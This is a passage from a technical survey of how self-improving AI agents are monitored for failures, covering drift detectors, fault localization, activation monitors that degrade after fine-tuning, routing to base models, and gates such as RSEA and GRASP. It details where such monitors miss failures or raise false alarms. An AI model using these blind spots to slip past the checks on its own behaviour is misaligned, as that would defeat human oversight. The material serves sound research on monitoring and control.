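The drift begins at step 4 and triggers the alarm at step 7. The other run has the most surprising single step, but its total falls again without triggering the alarm. A detector that judged each step separately could not catch the first run without also flagging the second.

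The monitor keeps a separate total for each channel and compares the largest with the threshold θ, so that quiet channels don't dilute a change in another. Dubey takes the highest total from each of a set of healthy runs and sets θ so that only a chosen share of these totals, such as 5%, exceed it.

### What the monitor caught

Dubey assembled 2,823 runs from Gemini 2.5 Flash and three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Most of the tests injected a fault at a known step. Detection rates across nine datasets depended heavily on the kind of fault:

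| Injected fault | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Looping | 48–100% |
| Goal drift | 66–86% on four of five datasets |
| Cascading tool errors | 17–100% |
| Malformed tool output | 5–50% |
| Wrong document retrieved | 0–20% |

The last two faults corrupt what the agent reads but may not change how it behaves. Adding features that compare each tool's result with the agent's query raised the detection rate for corrupted content from 28% to 59%.

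In Dubey's example runs, alarms came one step after the fault. But CUSUM needs time to accumulate evidence. When at most three steps remained after the fault, its detection rate was only nine percentage points higher than that of a Mahalanobis distance, which scores each step separately. When nine or more steps remained, it was 40 points higher.

False alarms exceeded the 5% target. On one set of runs, the monitor flagged 11 of 63 correct runs (17%) and caught 54% of failures. On the same runs, two simple checks together caught 96% of failures and flagged none of the correct runs. One recomputed the agent's stated total from the tool results, and the other confirmed that the agent had made every required call. Dubey wrote the checks after inspecting these failures, but they also caught 93% of failures in 120 later runs, again without a false alarm. The checks work only where the operator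 knows what a correct run must contain, which is less likely on an unfamiliar task.

The monitor did poorly on failures that arose naturally. Of 30 runs with more random sampling, 11 failed. The monitor ranked these failures no better than chance and caught one of three invented counts. It also flagged 36% of healthy runs, even after an adjustment for the sampling.

### From alarm to repair

Dubey also reports that a repair step recovered 45% of failures, but the simple checks had flagged those runs, not the CUSUM monitor. The agent went back to the last step at which it had gathered facts and tried again. How often it succeeded on 55 wrong runs depended on what it was told:

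| Information given to the agent | Runs recovered |
|---|---|
| None (a fresh attempt) | 16% |
| A request to check its work | 36% |
| Which check had failed | 45% |
| Which check had failed, with the values | 36% |

Naming the failed check raised overall success from 52% to 73% across 120 runs. It broke no correct runs, because the checks hadn't flagged any of them.

In a separate test, the monitor's alarms triggered retries in live runs with injected faults. The agent recovered only from goal drift, in four of five runs. When a tool was broken, a retry fetched the same bad result. Intervening did end loops after 10 steps instead of 30. The same model made every retry, so these results don't show whether a base agent would have done better, though it would presumably have met the same broken tool.

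### Finding the faulty step

Going back to an earlier step requires knowing where the run went wrong. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to find the first faulty step in a run. To make the training data, they took good runs in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web browsing and embodied tasks (where an agent acts in a simulated physical setting), altered one step of each, and had a strong language model continue from the mistake. The alterations produced three kinds of fault: errors that made the task fail, needless steps such as loops, and continuing after the task had become impossible or was already finished.

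This gave 31,742 faulty runs, each paired with its original. Human reviewers agreed with the recorded position of the fault in 94.5% of a sample of 500.

Training raised the model's F1 score, which balances missed faults against false alarms, from 70.4% to 81.8% for detecting faulty runs. Its accuracy at locating the fault rose from 5.5% to 53.8%. An answer counted as correct only if it gave the right step and roughly described the error, because models often guessed the step without identifying what was wrong with it.

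Half of the test runs were faulty, which is probably a far higher share than in ordinary use. A detector with roughly these scores might catch 82% of faulty runs and wrongly flag 17% of normal ones. If 50 runs in 1,000 were faulty, it would catch 41 of them and raise about 160 false alarms.

TrajAD is designed to check a run at regular intervals and, if it finds a fault, restore the environment to its state before the faulty step and let the agent try again. Liu and colleagues did not measure how many tasks this saves from failure. If the detector flags a step after the faulty one, the mistake stays in the history and may cause more errors, while flagging too early a step discards good work.

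### Predicting errors from a model's mechanisms

An unfamiliar input does harm only if the model gets it wrong. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict these errors by testing whether the model was still using the method that worked on familiar inputs. In one task, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had to say whether an item's cost lay between two prices. The researchers located where the model stored intermediate results, such as whether the cost was above the lower price, by copying internal values from one question into another and checking that the answer changed as expected.

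Suppose a new question gives prices in lira instead of dollars. The researchers' main technique, counterfactual simulation, copies the intermediate result from the lira question into several dollar questions that the model answered correctly. If its answers to the dollar questions then match what the copied result implies, the model is probably still using its usual method, so its answer to the lira question is probably right.

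The table gives AUROCs for separating right answers from wrong ones after such changes. The confidence column shows the best of four versions, and the probe is a classifier trained on the model's internal state at the end of the prompt:

| Task and change | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing prices, new currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Completing a sentence with the right name, new language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
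| Recalling facts, new examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice questions, distracting text | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Following an instruction, longer prompt | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten changes tested. The probe scored higher on familiar price questions, 0.955 against 0.907, so testing only on familiar data would have led to choosing the wrong detector.

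These tests covered single answers to tasks whose mechanism researchers at least partly understood. Nobody has a comparable account of how a model fixes a bug over 40 steps. The method also needs access to the model's internals and several extra passes per question. Even with this method, a router would need to estimate the base agent's chance of being right.

### New tools, domains and agents

The natural test of a detector's claim to generalise is to try it on tools, domains and agents that it was not fitted to. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, did not do this. Their monitor learns from runs labelled only as successes or failures, and it caught 56% to 93% of failing runs, depending on the benchmark, with a threshold set for 10% false alarms. But the training and test runs came from the same four benchmarks. The other detectors faced more demanding tests:

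| Detector | New domains or tools | New agents |
|---|---|---|
| Dubey's monitor | Two outside benchmarks: AUROC 0.745 and 0.779 | From Qwen to Llama: AUROC 0.527 |
| TrajAD | Embodied tasks: F1 83.1%, fault located 38.3% | Not tested separately |
| Counterfactual simulation | New wording, languages and formats, but the same tasks | Fitted to each model |

Dubey's monitor was less useful on the outside benchmarks than its AUROCs suggest. On the first benchmark, when allowed a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught only 4.8% of failures, about what random flagging would achieve. There, 61% of failures ended within three steps of the fault, which left CUSUM little time to detect them. On the second benchmark, the monitor caught 31.1% of failures.

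Liu and colleagues trained a version of TrajAD without embodied tasks, then tested it on them. It detected faults almost as well as the version whose training included those tasks (F1 of 83.1% against 83.8%) but located the faults less often (38.3% against 52.5%). The researchers made the faults in the same three ways as before, so the test covers a new domain but not new kinds of fault.

The task and tools stayed the same when the model changed from Qwen to Llama, but the monitor fitted to Qwen's runs flagged 75% of Llama's healthy runs, and its ranking was close to chance. Refitting the monitor on Llama's healthy runs raised its AUROC to 0.885.

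### When healthy behaviour changes

One update usually changes a self-improving agent less than swapping Qwen for Llama would, but the agent keeps changing. If it learns to finish a task in four steps instead of ten, a monitor fitted to the old runs may flag the improvement as a fault. Refitting the monitor on recent runs after every update avoids this but can hide a gradual decline, as can a gate that compares each version only with its predecessor. Keeping some of the base agent's runs for comparison would make the total change visible.

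*RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests on which two versions take different actions, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. This identifies requests for the operator to inspect, but doesn't show which version is better.

Detectors that read a model's internal activations can also go out of date. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained simple detectors of harmful requests, private information and other safety concerns on two small models. Duan then changed the models but left the detectors as they were:

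| Change to the model | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization (storing weights less precisely) | 1–3% of cases | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 43% | 14% |
| Fine-tuning a quantized model | 54% | 14% |

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found the same contrast on another small model, where fine-tuning lowered the AUROC of standard detectors by 8 to 10 points.

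The information was usually still in the model but in a slightly different form. To repair a detector, Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, learned a mapping from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the old detector to the result. In all 111 cases that needed repair, this recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought it above 0.70. An operator who keeps the base model for fallback already has the old model that this repair requires. Duan tested single prompts after one round of tuning, so it isn't known whether the repair would still work after many rounds of self-improvement.

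*Recursive Governance* (2026) recommends a stricter rule. When a provider releases a new model version, the operator should suspend the agent, discard the old baseline and build a new one before returning the agent to service. If the same rule applied to memory edits, an agent that edits its memory after every task would hardly ever be in service unless the operator released its changes in batches.

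### Alarms when the surroundings change

Familiar behaviour can also stop working because the environment has changed. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had language models write programs for five tasks and improve them over several rounds. They then froze the programs and changed the environment in ways that left each task possible. In a submarine game, for example, they made the divers swim away from the submarine that had to rescue them. One program checked that the number of divers on board increased when the submarine reached a diver. The submarine never reached another diver, so the check never applied, and rescues fell to zero without an alarm.

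The table compares the checks in programs written by OpenAI's Codex with a general monitor that learned normal ranges from 20 ordinary runs:

| Task | Failures missed by own checks | Failures missed by monitor | Monitor's alarms where the program still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine game | 52% | 5% | 69% |
| Platform game | 55% | 18% | 58% |
| Scaling an online service | 64% | 0% | 52% |
| Compiling daily reports | 89% | 61% | 40% |

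On the fifth task, a survival game, the programs' own checks caught all eight failures, while the monitor raised alarms on 68% of ordinary days. In the first three tasks, the monitor caught most failures but also flagged more than half of the changed cases in which the program still worked. A system that fell back at every alarm would often replace a working program. A simpler rule, which raised an alarm when successes fell below half their usual number, missed 7% to 9% of failures in those tasks and flagged at most 11% of the working cases. This rule couldn't be used for the reports, because the program couldn't check whether a report was correct.

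Some of the missed failures came from how the researchers worded the request for checks. When they told Codex that only a failed check would call it back, the share of failures it missed fell from 69% to 6% on new submarine programs and from 95% to 0% on new report programs. Three open models given the same message still missed 84% to 100% of failures on the report task.

Codex could also repair most failures that its checks had missed. Without being told what had changed, it fixed 69 of 77 in the submarine game, all 37 in the online service and all 55 in the reports. Falling back to the original program would probably have been a poor alternative for the online service, because even before the environment changed, that program met its target in only 0.7 of 16 hours, compared with about 15 for the improved one.

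## Experiments on choosing a model for each input

Detecting an out-of-distribution input helps only if the system can then do something better than continue as usual. A router chooses which system handles each input. Researchers have tested routers that choose between a plain model and an agent, between tuned and untuned weights, and between a small model and a larger one. None of these experiments tested routing between a self-improved agent and its own base agent, but they show how well a router can predict which of two systems will do better and how much overhead routing adds.

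### Routing by similar past cases

Running a full agent on every question wastes time if a plain model can answer many of them in one step. In *Learning Agent Routing From Early Experience*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built BoundaryRouter to choose between the two. The plain model is GPT-4o, and the agent plans with Claude Sonnet 4 and calls tools through GPT-4o.

Both systems first answer 87 seed questions. Of these, 57 come from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, and 30 from GAIA, a set of open-ended tasks that often need several steps. BoundaryRouter stores each question with both answers and the time each system took, but not the correct answer. For each new question, it retrieves the most similar stored cases. A language model then reads them and picks a system, using a written rubric for weighing likely quality against time.

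The researchers tested BoundaryRouter on the seed questions themselves, on paraphrases of them, and on new questions from the same two benchmarks, which they call out-of-domain. The table gives accuracy and average time per question:

| Questions | Plain model | Agent | BoundaryRouter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 52.8%, 4 s | 77.0%, 265 s | 71.3%, 102 s |
| Paraphrased | 54%, 2 s | 79.3%, 170 s | 71.3%, 93 s |
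| New | 64%, 5 s | 87%, 232 s | 77%, 92 s |

A router that sent a random 38% of the new questions to the agent would take about as long as BoundaryRouter and gain 38% of the agent's lead in accuracy. BoundaryRouter gained 57% of that lead. It gained 76% on the seed questions for a similar share of the time, but its memory already held those exact questions with both systems' answers.

Much of BoundaryRouter's success on new questions came from GAIA, where the agent was far better than the plain model. On new MMLU questions, BoundaryRouter used 22% of the agent's extra time and gained 14% of its extra accuracy, which is no better than choosing at random. Sending every GAIA question to the agent and every MMLU question to the plain model would have scored about 79% overall, two points more than BoundaryRouter, but would have taken 138 seconds per question.

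Wang, Qiu and colleagues also scored the routing decisions, using an average of F1 scores. With GPT-5 making the decisions, the average was 0.83 on seed questions, 0.81 on paraphrases and 0.61 on new questions. GPT-5's F1 for identifying the MMLU questions that should go to the agent fell from 0.86 on seed questions to 0.32 on new ones. The agent counts as the right choice when both systems fail, so sending it questions that neither system answers correctly raises the score, even though the agent is slower.

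The memory of past cases did not always help on new questions. GPT-5 scored only 0.26 when deciding from a general description of the two systems, so it gained a lot from BoundaryRouter. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.58 with the description and 0.54 with BoundaryRouter, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.56 with both. Wang, Qiu and colleagues conclude that BoundaryRouter was best on new questions for all three models, but in these figures it beat the description only for GPT-5.

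### Adapters and the option of using none

A LoRA adapter adds a small correction to the output of a layer in the model:

output = Wx + BAx

Here x is the layer's input, W holds the frozen base weights, and B and A are the adapter's small matrices. Leaving out BAx restores the base model, so many specialists can share one copy of it, with a router choosing which adapters to add for each query. The router can fall back to the base model only if it has the option of adding no adapters.

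LORAUTER, which Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues (2026) describe in *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations*, has no such option. It uses 48 adapters for Llama-2, each trained on one language task, such as translation or judging the sentiment of a review. LORAUTER represents each task by the average embedding (numerical representation) of example queries. It finds the three tasks most similar to a new query and mixes their adapters.

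On familiar tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model with LORAUTER achieved 101.2% of the score it got with the task's own adapter. The researchers then made each task unfamiliar by removing its adapter and its example queries. LORAUTER's relative score fell to 88.4% with a mixture of three adapters and 81.8% with only one. All these scores are relative to the task's own adapter, so they don't show whether the base model alone would have done better on the unfamiliar tasks.

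The mixing formula explains why LORAUTER can't ignore its adapters. Each adapter's weight depends on the similarity s between its task and the query:

weight_i = e^(s_i/0.2) / Σ_j e^(s_j/0.2)

If the three similarities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A query much further from every task, with similarities of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1, gets the same weights, because they depend only on the differences between the similarities. The unfamiliar query therefore still gets the adapters at full strength. One possible remedy is to add a "no adapter" option with a fixed similarity of, say, 0.4. This option would receive 5% of the weight for the first query and 52% for the second.

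D Souza, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAWeaver*, provide the missing comparison with the base. Their router prefers adapters that push a query's internal representation in the same direction as they push examples from their own training tasks. It also always adds adapters, but the researchers report scores for the base alone. These are the results for Llama-2-7B on benchmarks outside the adapters' training tasks:

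| Benchmark | No adapter | LoRAWeaver | Six other routers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 39.3 | 40.5 | 36.2–39.4 |
| MMLU | 30.2 | 47.9 | 42.3–49.3 |
| AQuA (algebra questions) | 16.5 | 23.6 | 18.1–26.8 |
| GSM8K | 0.0 | 3.9 | 2.3–4.6 |

Five of the six other routers did worse on BBH than the base model with no adapter, but every router did much better than the base on MMLU. For LoRARetriever, an earlier router that matches queries to the adapters' training data, switching off the adapters on all unfamiliar benchmarks would have gained 3.0 points on BBH and lost 12.7 on MMLU. Both benchmarks were unfamiliar, so unfamiliarity alone was not enough to determine when the router should use the base.

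These tests use a pretrained model as the base, and its score of zero on GSM8K suggests that it often failed to answer in the required form. Some of the adapters' benefit may therefore come from teaching the model to follow instructions. An instruction-following base agent would probably have been harder to beat.

*Adaptive Minds* (Shekar and Krishnan, 2025) gives the base model a description of each adapter and lets it decide which to call, or answer without one. This worked well when a suitable adapter existed. On a benchmark of database queries, the base model scored 12.3%, the matching adapter 41.7% and the routed system 39.7%.

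None of the adapters suited GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and single-step routing scored 20.7 points below the base model on it. Shekar and Krishnan attribute this to adapters whose answers did not fit the format the scorer required. A slower mode, in which the base model consults adapters over several steps but writes the final answer itself, scored within 1.3 points of the base model alone. A "no adapter" option therefore helps little if the router does not choose it when it should.

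A router does not need to be a large model to recognise unsuitable queries. In *Guarded Query Routing for Large Language Models*, Šléher, Brach and colleagues (2025) tested routers on questions about law, finance and healthcare, and on seven datasets of queries from outside those fields. WideMLP, a small classifier that ignores word order, had the best trade-off between accuracy and speed when combined with OOD detection. It sorted queries with 88% accuracy and took less than 4 milliseconds, but these results do not show which model would answer the outside queries best.

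### Stepping up and stepping back

These routers decide before an answer begins. In "self-escalation", which Shaikh (2026) studies in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, a small model starts to answer while the system keeps estimating its chance of success. If the estimate drops too low, a larger model takes over. Shaikh's simplest rule compares taking over now with letting the small model finish, and hands over at token t if

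estimated chance of success < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L

In Shaikh's simulation, the larger model's chance of success (q) is 0.9, the penalty for handing over (γ) is 0.15, the penalty for a wrong answer (L) is 1, the penalty for each further token from the small model (κ) is 0.002, and the length of the small model's full answer (T) is 40 tokens. The threshold is 0.83 at the first token and 0.75 at the last.

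The small model in this simulation succeeds 60% of the time, so the rule hands over most queries at the first token. This is too early, because a few more tokens would often show whether the answer was going well. A better rule accounts for the value of that information. Its threshold stays below 0.1 until the last token, where the threshold rises to 0.75. This rule was 96.0% accurate, compared with 93.4% for the simple rule, and it cost less.

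Shaikh then tested a version with a constant threshold on real models, using 257 Python problems and versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The system estimated the chance of success from how uncertain the small model had been about its tokens so far:

| System | Problems solved | Tokens generated, relative to small model |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 62.3% | 1.00 |
| Hand over during the answer | 74.7% | 0.98 |
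| Hand over after a complete answer | 75.0% | 1.41 |
| Larger model alone | 80.9% | not reported |

The system handed 37% of the problems to the larger model, on average 29% of the way through the answer. Handing over the same share at random would have solved about 69%. The system generated slightly fewer tokens than the small model alone because it abandoned many failing answers early, but it used more computation in total because each token from the larger model takes nearly five times as much.

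Early decisions also rely on a less accurate estimate. Its AUROC for predicting success rose from 0.51 near the start of an answer to 0.76 at the end. The most harmful errors are confident wrong answers, which never trigger a handover. When Shaikh made 30% of the failures in the simulation look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of queries handed over fell from 47% to 37%. A self-improved agent may have the same problem if tuning has made it confident on unfamiliar inputs.

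A false alarm does much less harm when the fallback is a stronger model than when it is a base agent. Shaikh's larger model solved 54 of the 97 problems that the small one failed, and the reported totals imply that it failed only six that the small one solved. A false alarm therefore wasted computation but rarely lost a correct answer. A base agent may be far worse than its improved version on familiar tasks, as on WebShop, so a false alarm would usually replace a good attempt with a poor one.

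The same formula can describe falling back to the base agent. If the base agent had a 55% chance of success and the costs stayed the same, the final threshold would fall from 0.75 to 0.40. But the base agent may fail on the same inputs as the improved agent. Even in Shaikh's test, both models failed on 43 of the 257 problems.

If a stronger model is available, switching to it may be a better response to an unfamiliar input than falling back to the base model. Falling back makes more sense when the operator already uses the strongest available model, can't afford a larger one, or has evidence that self-improvement caused the problem.

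### A fast check followed by a slower decision

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system for robots that separates detecting something unusual from deciding what to do about it. AESOP compares a text description of what a drone sees with descriptions from past safe flights. If the scene looks unusual, AESOP uses a language model to decide whether the drone can continue or should go to one of several recovery areas. In one simulated flight, the comparison took 0.05 seconds and the language model took 1.3 seconds.

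A drone that keeps moving while it waits for the language model to decide can lose the ability to reach some recovery areas. AESOP therefore plans a path to each area and makes all the paths begin with the same movements. The drone follows this shared beginning during the wait, so it can still reach any of the areas. In 500 simulated scenarios, AESOP always reached the area that the language model chose. A planner that kept recovery paths but ignored the delay succeeded 23% of the time, and one that planned a recovery only after detecting danger succeeded 15% of the time.

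These rates measure only whether the drone reached the chosen area. The researchers tested separately whether the choices were right, using text descriptions of unusual scenes for an air taxi. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous scenes and 10% of the harmless ones. In tests with a physical drone's computer, GPT-4 took 19 seconds on average to reply, while the simulation allowed 1.5 seconds.

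A second check could make routing worthwhile even with a poor detector. In the earlier example with 1,000 inputs, routing lowered the average score by 0.6 points because the losses from 90 false alarms outweighed the gains from 80 useful handovers. If a slower check approved 89% of the useful handovers and 10% of the false alarms, about 71 useful handovers and nine false alarms would remain, and routing would raise the average score by 0.9 points. A real check might not reach these rates, because judging which agent will do better may be harder than judging whether a landing site is on fire.

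Later language-model systems also use a quick signal to decide when slower reasoning is worthwhile. Adaptive Minds measures the base model's uncertainty over the first 16 tokens of an answer, then sends queries with low uncertainty to the single-step router and those with high uncertainty to the slower multi-step mode. Shekar and Krishnan chose the uncertainty thresholds on internal queries and did not test how much the results depend on the thresholds. Adaptive Minds has no equivalent of AESOP's protected recovery paths. A language-model agent could imitate those paths by postponing actions it can't undo, such as sending an email, until the slower check has finished.

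### Blending the two sets of weights

Instead of choosing between the base and tuned models, an operator can average their weights:

blended weights = (1 − α) × base weights + α × tuned weights

WiSE-FT blends the weights of the base and tuned models, where α = 0 gives the base model and α = 1 gives the tuned one. With a LoRA adapter, blending multiplies the adapter's correction by α. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) tested the method on image models that could already classify images before tuning. On six additional distribution shifts, blending consistently improved accuracy without lowering accuracy on familiar images.

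The curvature argument suggests why a compromise can work well. Suppose the base model is at a minimum of the old-task loss, the tuned model is at a minimum of the new-task loss, and both losses are quadratic. Each loss rises with the square of the distance from its minimum, so a model halfway between the two has a quarter of the tuned model's increase in old-task loss and three quarters of its reduction in new-task loss. Real losses need not have this shape, and a blend of two good networks can be worse than either, so an operator has to choose α by testing.

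Dang, Baek and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025). During supervised fine-tuning on reasoning problems, their models became more likely to solve a problem on one attempt, but pass@k soon fell. Averaging the latest weights with weights from early in tuning almost completely restored pass@k and also improved single-attempt performance. Reinforcement learning that started from the averaged model then produced better results with less data.

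This is only indirect evidence for fallback, because Dang and colleagues blended models from two stages of the same tuning run, rather than the tuned model and its original base, and because pass@k measures whether a model still finds varied solutions, not how well it handles unfamiliar tasks. The stronger evidence about unfamiliar inputs comes from image models.

Blending needs no detector and only one model at run time, so it avoids false alarms and switching delays, but it applies the same compromise to every input. If the tuned model is much better on familiar inputs and much worse on a recognisable group of others, a good router can beat any single blend. Blending also can't repair changes to the harness, because two sets of instructions or two pieces of code can't be blended.

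### Switching in the middle of a task

When a router switches models after a late warning, the task is already under way. In Shaikh's design, the first model passes on its partial reasoning, its tool calls and their results, and any evidence it has retrieved, all as text. It can't usefully pass on its internal state because the second model represents text differently. The second model has to process the text it receives before it can continue.

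A base model could load its tuned version's saved state because the two have the same architecture, but it would then continue from values that it would not have computed itself. Re-reading the history avoids this mismatch, but if each step adds 2,000 tokens, a base agent that takes over after ten steps must first read 20,000 tokens. If the improved agent later takes over again, it must read whatever the base agent has added. LoRAWeaver avoids switching during an answer by choosing adapters only once for each input.

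The history may also mislead the base agent, because it can contain mistakes that lead to more mistakes and may mention skills or commands that exist only in the improved agent's harness. Shaikh's experiment doesn't show how much an inherited history helps or hurts, because the larger model's results came from separate attempts at the original problems.

One alternative is to give the base agent only the original request and the facts a tool has confirmed. Another is to restart the task, but this discards any useful work along with the faulty reasoning, and the agent might repeat an action such as a payment. A direct test would compare the same base agent's results when it receives the full history, a short summary or a fresh start.

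The resources needed to keep both versions ready depend on what changed. A fully tuned second copy of a model with 7 billion weights needs another 14 GB at two bytes per weight. D Souza and colleagues' adapters for a model of that size take about 6 MB each at the same precision, and choosing among all 48 adds about 0.3 seconds per query on their hardware. In Adaptive Minds, switching adapters takes less than a millisecond, and keeping the adapters in GPU memory uses 0.8 GB more than loading them on demand. If the agent changed only its harness, both versions can use the same running model, but the operator must keep the old prompts, tools and control code working alongside the new ones.

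## Experiments on gates that keep the base agent by default

An operator can keep the base agent until a changed version beats it on test tasks, instead of routing each input. Researchers built several such gates in 2026. The gates blocked many bad changes, but some versions that passed still did worse than the base agent on kinds of tasks that the test left out.

### Starting from an empty state

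In *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026) introduced RSEA, an agent that rewrites its own instructions while its model's weights stay fixed. The instructions, which they call its state, consist of a short strategy, a list of skills and a playbook of step-by-step procedures. RSEA adds them to the prompt of ReAct, a standard loop in which the model reasons, acts and reads the result. ReAct is the base agent because RSEA with an empty state is the same as ReAct.

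The researchers divide the development tasks into a practice set and a validation set. RSEA then works as follows:

1. Score the empty state on the validation tasks and record it as the best state so far.
2. Run the current state on the practice tasks.
3. Have the model rewrite the whole state after reading a sample of successful and failed attempts.
4. Score the rewritten state on the validation tasks.
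5. If it does at least as well as the current state, make it the current state.
6. If it does strictly better than the best state so far, record it as the new best.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 a fixed number of times, then return the best state.

Suppose the empty state, which is the base agent, solves 10 validation tasks. The first rewrite also solves 10, so the next rewrite builds on it, but the empty state remains the best state. The second rewrite solves 9, and RSEA discards it. The third solves 12 and becomes the best state. If the third had solved only 10, RSEA would have returned the base agent.

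The best score starts at the base agent's score and can only rise, so small losses on the validation tasks can't accumulate the way they can when a gate compares each version only with its predecessor. This guarantee covers only the validation tasks. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a version chosen on a small validation set can still do worse on the test tasks.

### One collapse avoided

Nguyen and colleagues compared RSEA with the base agent and several existing methods, which they re-implemented on the same models. In one of these, Dynamic Cheatsheet, the agent keeps a single sheet of notes and rewrites it as it works through the tasks, with no held-out test. Agent Workflow Memory has no gate either. WebShop scores run from 0 to 1, and the other figures are success rates:

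| Benchmark | Test tasks | Base agent | RSEA | Dynamic Cheatsheet | Agent Workflow Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 134, five runs | 64.6% | 69.3% | 70.7% | 65.4% |
| GAIA | 30 | 16.7% | 13.3% | – | – |
| τ-bench (retail customer service) | 60 | 41.7% | 40.0% | 36.7% | 51.7% |
| WebShop | 100 | 0.429 | 0.437 | 0.136 | 0.460 |

On WebShop, every rewritten state lowered the validation score, so RSEA returned the base agent. The scores of 0.437 and 0.429 therefore come from the same agent and differ only by noise. Dynamic Cheatsheet scored less than a third as high as the base agent.

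This doesn't prove that the gate caused the difference, because Dynamic Cheatsheet also differs from RSEA in what it stores and when it updates. Agent Workflow Memory, which has no gate, had the best score on both WebShop and τ-bench.

Nguyen and colleagues also make a closer comparison, between RSEA and a version that chose its best state on the practice tasks instead of the validation tasks. On ALFWorld, the state this version chose solved 100% of the practice tasks and 66.7% of the test tasks. Ordinary RSEA solved 67.3% of the test tasks and the base agent 63.6%. Scores on the practice tasks badly overstated test performance, but choosing by them barely lowered it. The comparison is reported only for ALFWorld, where the rewritten states were helpful anyway, and not for WebShop, where the gate had bad states to reject.

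Most of the samples are small. On τ-bench, the best validation score rose from 0.20 to 0.36 during the rewriting, but RSEA then solved 24 of the 60 test tasks, one fewer than the base agent. On GAIA it solved four of 30, also one fewer than the base agent.

The gain on ALFWorld was statistically significant. But letting the base agent reflect on its failures and retry improved it more than RSEA's rewriting did, raising it to 76.4%. RSEA with the same retries reached 79.4%.

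The average score can also rise while performance on some tasks falls. On ALFWorld, RSEA raised the success rate for examining objects from 6.7% to 26.7% but lowered the rate for cleaning them from 80.0% to 73.5%. A gate that checks only the average score will accept such a change.

### A limit on regressions

*GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) adds a limit on regressions. The experiments mainly used clinical record systems, where agents had to look up patients' results and submit medication orders in the correct form. The agents' skill library starts empty and can hold at most ten skills. After each batch of practice tasks, the model groups its failures by cause and proposes up to four edits, each adding, changing or removing one skill.

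GRASP tests each edit on up to 36 earlier practice tasks, half of which the agent had failed and half of which it had passed. It first runs the current library on them again, because results can vary between runs and the library may have changed since. Let F be the number of formerly failed tasks that an edited library passes, and R the number of formerly passed tasks that it fails. F₀ and R₀ are the same counts for the current library. GRASP accepts an edit only if

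(F − F₀) − (R − R₀) > 0 and R ≤ R₀

Suppose the current library passes three of the formerly failed tasks and fails two of the formerly passed ones. GRASP would reject an edit that raises these counts to nine and three, a net gain of five tasks, because R rises from two to three. It would accept an edit that raises the first count to six and leaves the second at two, even though the net gain is only three.

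Because the limit applies to the number of failures, an edit may break a task that the current library passes if it repairs another from the same group. GRASP also compares each edit with the current library rather than the base agent, so small losses on untested tasks could still accumulate.

With gpt-oss-120b, the gate accepted 16% of the proposed edits. The final library solved 88.8% of new tasks of familiar types, compared with 40.6% for the base agent. Accepting every proposed edit lowered the result to 63.5%. Running all the tests but choosing an edit at random gave 67.2%, so the benefit came from using the test results rather than from the extra computation. The tests made up most of the model calls, 411 of 534 per batch.

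### Gains and losses on new types of task

Moll and colleagues also held back two of the ten task types in each of two clinical benchmarks, which gave 60 OOD test tasks per benchmark. The table gives the success rates on these tasks, with the standard deviation between training runs:

| Model | MedAgentBench, no skills | MedAgentBench, GRASP | MedAgentBench-v2, no skills | MedAgentBench-v2, GRASP |
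|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.7 ± 3.2 | 56.3 ± 14.5 | 75.2 ± 7.3 | 86.0 ± 1.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.1 ± 0.7 | 52.3 ± 14.7 | 83.6 ± 1.3 | 67.0 ± 22.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 18.1 ± 3.5 | 41.7 ± 20.9 | 76.3 ± 3.0 | 80.0 ± 3.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.3 ± 0.6 | 27.2 ± 16.9 | 84.9 ± 0.7 | 82.8 ± 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7 ± 1.6 | 80.6 ± 6.7 | 82.7 ± 3.4 | 80.0 ± 4.7 |

On MedAgentBench, falling back to the base agent for unfamiliar task types would have made performance much worse with all five models. On MedAgentBench-v2, it would have improved performance with three of them, although the difference is under three points for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4.

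The base agent's own success rate may explain much of the contrast. An agent that already solves about 80% of the tasks has many more successes to lose than one that fails more than 80%. The new task types also used the same record system as the familiar ones. One learned skill, including a timezone in every date and time, is useful for any task in that system.

Skills that had passed the gate and helped the agent with one interface left it slightly worse than its base with another. On FHIR-AgentBench, a third clinical benchmark with different tools, gpt-oss-120b solved 51.5% of the tasks without skills, 47.2% with skills learned on MedAgentBench, and 45.7% with skills learned on MedAgentBench's second version. Moll and colleagues attribute the drop to malformed calls, which the agent made because its skills were written for a different interface.

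### When a router would help DeepSeek

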